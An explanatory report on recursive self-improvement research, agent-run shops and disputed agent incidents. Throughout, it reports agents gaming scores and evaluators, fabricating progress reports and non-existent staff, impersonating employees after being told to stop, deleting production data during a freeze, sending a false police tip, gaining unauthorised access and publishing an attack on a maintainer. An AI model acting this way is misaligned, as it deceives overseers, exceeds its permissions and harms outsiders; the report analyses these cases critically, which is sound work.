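The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own tools, but not the human-written step that turned test logs into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that proposes changes and can also rewrite itself.

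On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier system, but they did much better outside coding. They reached a median score of 0.71 out of 1 at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, compared with 0 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.59 for a version that people had adapted to the task. The difference between 0.71 and 0.59 was not statistically significant, so the self-editing step matched the work of human engineers but did not clearly beat it. The starting score of zero also makes the gain look larger than it was, because the first agent had answered in the wrong format.

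Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and gave them the unfamiliar task of improving an agent that grades answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the proposing part fixed while it produced 50 new agents. The median gain was 0 with the original proposing part and 0.63 with the evolved one. It was still 0.62 when the researchers transferred the evolved proposing part without the task-solving part it had evolved with. During the earlier runs, the proposing part had built a record of which changes worked and a memory for its conclusions.

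This is the most direct evidence that any of these systems improved its ability to improve. But the evolved hyperagents' advantage was mainly a head start. When the system started from scratch on the grading task and could keep revising itself for 200 rounds, it scored 0.61, which was not significantly different from the 0.64 scored by hyperagents with earlier experience.

AIDE², from the start-up Weco, has the strongest result compared with the work of professional engineers. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), one agent rewrote another agent's code unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements that also helped on unfamiliar tasks. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that the improved agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco has not shown that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

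Other systems of 2026 change parts of the loop that people normally set. When progress stalls, *EvoX* (2026) has a model write a new search procedure. EvoX beat systems with human-written procedures on 96% of a set of mathematics and computing problems. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a second survey with the same title as Wen's, revises its evaluators along with its agents. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) goes further by changing the model itself, which designs teams of agents, judges their work and then trains on records of it. After two cycles, the model performed 1.2 to 1.6 times as well for each word fragment it wrote, but two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

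### Anthropic's agent-run alignment experiment

All these loops search for better code. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents also had to come up with research ideas and design experiments to test them. They worked on a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People may have to supervise future models that are more capable than they are, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

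Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models. The weak model labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot answers was better, and the strong model learned from these imperfect labels. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

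A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and the agents shared findings on a forum. They proposed ideas, designed every experiment and decided what to try next.

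The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. They had far more working hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect let them practise on the final test. Some agents also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The result shows that agents can make fast, cheap progress on a problem of this kind, but not that they are four times as good as human researchers.

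People had given each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without assigned directions, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, which works out to a little under 0.69. The vague directions therefore seem to have raised the score by nearly 0.3. In earlier trials, though, agents did worse when people prescribed a sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small preliminary test before committing to a full experiment.

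Anthropic later wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". This is fair for the five days if direction-setting includes choosing the problem and the scoring method. But according to the original report, the researchers also built the datasets, supplied working code for the existing methods and tried to remove patterns that agents could exploit. The agents found others anyway. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Another worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks and had to detect and disqualify the results.

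The methods transferred only partly to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not used to develop it. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and found an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at that scale. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are less tidy.

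### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

The agents may have succeeded through good judgment or by trying a great many ideas. Anthropic suggests that volume could make up for a lack of "research taste", the field's term for a sense of which ideas will work. The distinction matters because models are already very fast at carrying out experiments that someone else has defined. In one test, Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

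Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step while working with Claude. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. Because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the figure is useful for comparing models with one another but not with people.

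*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a direct comparison that separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is always the same model, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. The eight tasks include choosing training data and adapting an existing model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one specialised AI chip, which limits how far a model can succeed just by running many experiments.

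Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder and under the same limits as the models, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

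Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including the experts' pay. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled much more steadily, about every 14.6 months. Models' speed in matching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

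The interval is wide because the test had only eight tasks, on which the models' results differed enormously. It favoured people in one respect, because it compared the best expert on each task with a model's average over six attempts. It may have favoured the models in other respects. Every task gives quick and reliable scores, which research at the leading companies often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. In the attempts they reviewed, the best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

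The researchers also had a model classify 540 of the models' entries by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' entries did either, so the tasks may not reward invention. TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, because people chose the problem for every task. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to investigate.

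### Can such systems improve themselves without people?

Some of these systems already improve themselves in a narrow sense. AIDE² ran for eight days without human correction, and an agent that rewrites its own tools has changed part of itself. This does not show that such systems could keep improving without any human involvement.

One reason is that the code is only part of the agent. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was the harness, the code around the model. The highest score, 59.5%, came after researchers replaced the model with a newer one trained by Anthropic. The new model did no better than the old one in the original harness, so the agents' work on the harness mattered a great deal, but the agents could not have produced the new model.

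Higher task scores also do not necessarily make a system better at improving itself. The two skills overlap when the task is coding, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily be better at changing its own code. The transfer experiment with hyperagents is valuable because it measured skill at self-improvement separately, but the model was fixed and people chose the tasks and tests.

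The evaluator is the hardest part to hand over to AI systems. Once agents get full marks on a benchmark or learn to cheat, it stops being useful and someone has to replace it. In the experiment on faked tests, the loop gave its top score to the agent that had removed the markers. Since the loop favours high scorers as parents, it would have tended to build on that agent if no one had looked at the code. A system that is allowed to revise its own evaluator can also raise its score by making the test easier. Huxiu describes an earlier system whose AI judge gradually drifted toward giving high marks.

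Anthropic says it has not achieved recursive self-improvement, but argues that AI systems could greatly accelerate AI development without it, while people still choose the problems and write the tests. It reasons that most advances in AI are incremental and agents are good at that kind of work, so each researcher can direct far more of it than before.

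## Do AI systems design or run organisations?

An AI agent can manage an organisation that people designed. It can also assign the roles and write the rules for a team of other agents, or change how an organisation of people works by altering who reports to whom, who gets hired or which procedures staff follow. Readers can rarely tell from a headline about AI "running" something which of these happened. Most of the evidence concerns agents managing very small businesses, and much of it comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents by putting them in charge of real businesses.

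### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, it decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers' messages on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop. They also acted as the wholesaler, but the agent was not told this.

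The shop lost money. The agent, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused its biggest loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

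Andon Labs later installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 and says no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention". One agent launched a promotion that priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. Someone then asked whether the promotion was affordable, and the agent turned to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The machine's accounts alone would not have shown that the agent planned and carried out the promotion but checked the result only after an outsider's question.

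In the second phase, the partners moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and changed much of the organisation around it. They added software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Two more agents joined the business, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a custom merchandise designer called Clothius. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

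Anthropic lists the compulsory research among the most effective changes. Prices and promised waits both increased but became realistic. The chief executive, Seymour Cash, seems to have helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Clothius did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

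In the second phase, people who had watched the agent fail redesigned its organisation. They wrote the procedures, created the posts and filled them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the partners kept changing the set-up and did not run the old model with the new tools, or the new model without them. Staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made some of the metal cubes profitable.

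People also kept control of the money and of the top job. Claudius had no means of paying, so a person had to check every purchase. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that many colleagues had backed a name proposed by an employee called Mihir. Claudius mistook the vote for an election and announced that Mihir had won the post. The project's overseers had to step in and give it to Seymour Cash, as they had planned. Claudius also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which was below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

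Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people could hardly run the machine better. An Andon Labs agent did worse when about 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to obtain supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson explained that the agent does well with a single task but struggles with many requests at once.

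### Shops with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease and instructed Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and access to the internet. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

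Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but NBC News reports that people kept some control over Andon Market. Petersson, the co-founder Axel Backlund and their team built the technical systems, opened Luna's bank and email accounts, and continued to approve significant purchases. Their initial instructions listed priorities, such as hiring someone to run the shop day to day and deciding what to sell. The two accounts are compatible only if "decision-maker" means the person who proposes a decision and excludes anyone who can refuse it. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, is closer to NBC's account. It describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and taking the hard ones to a "Board".

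The employees describe Luna, the store's AI manager, as rather weak. One told Pirate Wires that the boss was "a damn near non-entity". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with the help of an AI that has a checklist. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because doing so would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked for it to be removed. Still, the clerk considered Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

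Andon Labs' second business, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at routine ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the limited amount of text the model can process at once, because it could no longer see earlier orders. That limit cannot explain all of Mona's mistakes. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026),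 Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode.

Neither business has made a profit. By September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. By May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, which Andon Labs hoped was mostly setup costs. That explanation was less convincing six months later. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

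### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026, Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), attributes the dismissal to the AI. So does the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

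Stan's account of the conversation logs describes a larger human role in the dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

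Of the five tasks, Luna wrote the standard and proposed the outcome. People noticed that the standard was not being enforced, put the question to Luna, approved its answer and dismissed the employee. Their question, whether a persistently late employee was still a good fit, was itself a strong hint. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The case is therefore weak evidence that an agent will dismiss people on its own initiative. It is better evidence that Luna did not enforce its own rules without a reminder.

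| Task | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Planning | Agents, within procedures that people wrote | Luna, from a list of priorities that people wrote | Mona |
| Doing the work | Agents online, people for deliveries and shelves | Luna online, employees in the shop | Mona online, baristas in the café |
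| Checking | Agents, customers and the project's overseers | Luna, employees and Andon Labs | Baristas and Andon Labs caught errors |
| Approving | People for purchases, agents for prices | People for large purchases and the dismissal | Mona for routine orders |

### A company staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, in which all the other staff and executives were AI agents. *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, his article in Wired in November 2025, describes the experience. The agents mostly did nothing until a message or calendar event triggered them, and then they often failed to stop. A joke about a company outing started a long exchange of planning messages that used up the agents' prepaid credit. Agents also reported progress they had made up, including user tests that never happened.

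Meetings became more useful once software limited how many times each agent could speak. After about three months, the company had a working prototype of a web application. Ratliff had set up the company, given the agents their jobs and prompted them to act. He also had to find out which of their reports were true. This is one journalist's experience with the models and tools of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. But it shows how an organisation chart can hide human direction. HurumoAI's would have shown a full set of executives, although very little happened unless Ratliff or a timer started it.

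### Teams that agents organise themselves

People chose the agents' roles in Project Vend and at HurumoAI. A harder test of organisational design is whether agents can choose roles and rules for each other that work better than those people give them.

The agents that built Cursor's browser worked better after people gave them different roles, while the agents that wrote the C compiler did so without a coordinator. People chose the structure in both projects, so neither shows whether agents could have chosen a better one.

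In Tang's experiment, a model designed teams of agents, but it also trained on records of the teams' work. Its gain therefore combines the effects of better team design and further training, and does not show how good the designs were. A direct comparison would give the same model the same tasks and budget, and vary only whether people or agents chose the structure. None of these projects made that comparison, so the evidence for self-designed teams is much weaker than the evidence for agents as programmers.

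Andon Labs' experience suggests two problems to look for in such a comparison. Agents built on the same model may fail together, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did, so a supervising agent may add cost without providing a real check. Agents can also reinforce one another's extreme behaviour. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence" until people rewrote their instructions. However, in one deployment where two agents ran daily operations under a third, Andon Labs saw no attempt in months to overrule or bypass the agent in charge.

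An agent's description of its organisation is not good evidence. When Petersson asked one vending agent who made sure that prices were fair, it described a four-person pricing team with a review process and regular audits. It gave four names when asked, but none of these people existed.

### Changing an organisation of people

Luna and Mona come closest to designing an organisation of people. They recruited staff, and Luna wrote at least one rule for them. But both were hiring for tiny new businesses that Andon Labs had decided to set up, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff. A stronger case would be an established organisation in which an agent diagnosed a problem, changed reporting lines or procedures, and had people working under the new arrangement months later. There is very little public evidence of such cases. AI companies delegate a growing share of their research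 to agents, which changes who does the work, but an agent need not have decided on that change.

Using AI to choose people for dismissal would not meet this standard. In July 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that 26 Meta employees had accused the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of using AI to target workers on medical, parental or family leave in a round of 8,000 layoffs. Even if the accusation is true, helping to choose whom to dismiss is different from deciding that the company should shrink or how it should work afterwards.

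Titles can also mislead. One of Andon Labs' vending agents created a board of directors for itself and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. The agent had no authority to give the chairman any powers, so the structure of the business changed only on paper. The mistaken election of Mihir failed for the same reason.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had been an assistant on the government's public services website. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so the legal authority remained with him.

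A system with no legal authority could still have power in practice if officials always followed its recommendations, because their approval might then be a formality. Tender records, unlike Diella's title, could show whether this happens. They would need to include what Diella recommended, whether officials could depart from it, how often they did, and whether any contract went to a different bidder as a result. The appointment shows that the government set the goal, but not who would plan a tender, evaluate the bids, check the evaluation and sign the contract.

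### Why organisations are harder to assess than software

Trial and error is slower for an AI system running a shop than for one writing code. A coding agent can use a test suite to check an edit within minutes, and it can try again thousands of times. A shop opens only once, and its AI manager may wait months to learn whether the range of goods was a mistake. By then the season, the staff and the AI model may all have changed.

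Profit also depends on more than how well the manager performs. Andon Market advertises itself on a chalkboard as the first AI-run store, and press coverage presumably brings in visitors who would never enter an ordinary gift shop. High rent or a poor choice of business could make a shop lose money even under a competent manager, and Andon Labs' founders said from the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. No human manager is running a matching shop with the same budget for comparison. The cost of the model is a large part of the losses, so a lower price for it could make Luna look like a better manager even if its decisions stayed the same.

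Errors can also harm outsiders who have no part in the experiment. Mona sent emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing office in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did this again, under a different colleague's name, after being told to stop. Developers can run faulty code in an isolated copy of a program, but there is no equivalent for dealings with a licensing office.

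Legal responsibility makes it even harder to find out what an agent would do alone. Andon Labs holds the lease on the San Francisco shop and employs its staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and it says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The company therefore cannot responsibly allow a bad dismissal or an illegal contract. For example, Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The staff member was right to step in, but this made it impossible to know whether the agents would have found the problem themselves.

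Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one, to see where the AI fails. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the idea because it released Pion, a platform for handing businesses over to agents, in September 2026. Still, the method would let a company compare an agent's decisions with its managers' at little risk. The company could not learn how customers and employees would have responded to the agent's decisions, because nobody would have carried them out.

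## When an agent does something unexpected, how can one tell whether a person directed it?

The dismissal at Andon Market looked like an AI's decision until the conversation logs showed that staff had prompted it. In most disputes about an agent's behaviour, such logs are not available at the start.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to stop the invoicing program from adding tax twice, and the agent does something else. It may have misread the request and removed all tax from discounted orders. It may have gone beyond the request and deleted every old invoice that contained the error. Or a person may have steered it in a way outsiders cannot see. The owner might have secretly ordered the deletion, or written a loose standing instruction months ago to clear up bad data without asking.

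Someone who knows the request can often tell whether the agent misread it or went too far. It is harder to rule out that a person steered the agent, because that means showing that no other message, setting or saved instruction led to the act. The explanations can also overlap, since a loose instruction makes an agent more likely to go too far.

### Agents that damaged the systems they worked on

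In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on the social network X that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, during a freeze he had ordered on all changes. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, which was wrong.

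On this account, the agent broke a clear instruction. Lemkin also blamed Replit for offering no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began keeping test and live data in separate databases. Both sides therefore treated a missing technical barrier as part of the cause. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked. A model produces such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

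Amazon and its critics disagree much more about an outage in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro reportedly determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". In Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a senior AWS employee says there were at least two such outages and calls them "small but entirely foreseeable".

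Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also said the report of a second AWS outage was false.

The two explanations of the December outage can both be true, because Amazon's concerns the permissions that people gave Kiro and the newspaper's concerns what Kiro did with them. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had operator-level permissions and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it also thought a check had been missing. But neither account includes what the engineers asked Kiro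 to do. Kiro may have gone far beyond a request to fix a small fault, or the engineers may have mistakenly asked for a complete rebuild.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss the failures. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools, and blames it on a user error that its systems allowed to spread. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a crash to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, "user error" describes only the last step, and the agent contributed to the failure even though it changed no code.

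### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

An AI company investigating its own models has much better records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, or did other things there that nobody had intended. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

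In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none.

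Nothing suggests that anyone asked the model for a false tip. People had told it to invent tasks and carry them out on pages that they had not chosen themselves. Those loose instructions allowed it to send a form, but pretending to be a witness did not follow from them. We can separate what people permitted from what the model added only because Anthropic disclosed the instructions.

Records of an agent's actions are of little use until someone reads them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been wrongly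 told that it was in a simulation, so it could plausibly have acted on a misunderstanding. To test this, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and the model still took offensive actions.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed it. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model a lasting identity and starts it on a schedule.

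Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account's public activity on GitHub continued for 59 hours, at regular intervals day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. A person working by hand would have had to sleep, so an agent was almost certainly running. However, a person could still have sent it an order at any point. The time of day did not help show whether someone had, because much of the activity responded to other people and followed their waking hours.

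The operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement reprinted by The Shamblog, the operator calls the project a social experiment and says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, although one line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing. After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but kept it running for six days.

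The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, a file called SOUL.md. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to champion free speech and not to stand down when it is right. It also includes the rule "Don't be an asshole" and contains nothing about attacking critics. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's writing.

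Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. The agent published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. It also later apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a person out to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous and could have made up the whole statement, including SOUL.md. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading. Profit from it would be a motive for staging the attack, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists launched it. These odds are the judgment of one person, who was the target of the attack.

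A log of the messages between the operator and the agent would largely settle whether the operator directed the attack, but Shambaugh did not have one. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company has the whole record. The agent's own account is unreliable. It wrote that its operator gave it guidance only after the attack, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

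Even if the operator's account is true, the operator contributed a good deal to the attack by giving the agent a blog, telling it to answer critics without asking first, and either writing combative instructions or letting the agent write them. Calling this an order would be misleading, but it was loose steering that made an attack of this kind more likely.

### Moltbook and the rhythm of posts

Shambaugh's reasons for considering human authorship include a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. But about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let people post as any of them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how far people had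 influenced the agents.

The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat". At set intervals, the software wakes an agent, which looks at the site and decides whether to post. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum interval of four hours. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should disturb the rhythm. Li's procedure had four steps:

1. List the gaps between successive posts for every author with at least five posts. Li left out comments, because agents can reply as soon as someone mentions them.
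2. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. This gives the coefficient of variation, a measure of irregularity.
3. Class authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.
4. Compare the classes with the order in which agents returned after a service interruption.

For example, gaps of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours have a coefficient of variation of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have a coefficient of about 1.3, although both sets average four hours.

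Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li traced six themes that had attracted attention back to their first posts, and none began with a clearly regular account. The themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an unclear account, but such posts became about a seventh as common after the interruption. The site's instructions had suggested the fifth theme, writing about "my human", and the evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

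Li had no agents known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the method. Irregular timing also has many possible causes besides human prompting. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that strict regularity is good evidence of automation, but points out that an unprompted agent may post irregularly because the site limits its use, a laptop shuts down or its owner runs out of credit. It may also wake on time but not post. If an agent posts at random on a share *p* of its heartbeats, its coefficient approaches √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts a quarter of the time would score about 0.87 and count as unclear even with no human involvement.

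The interruption may have distorted the results. An agent with sixty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the interruption, would have a coefficient of about 1.1 and so count as human-influenced. Li mentions removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing this one. In an analysis of shorter periods, the autonomous share varied from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% after the restart, so the overall figure depends heavily on the dates chosen.

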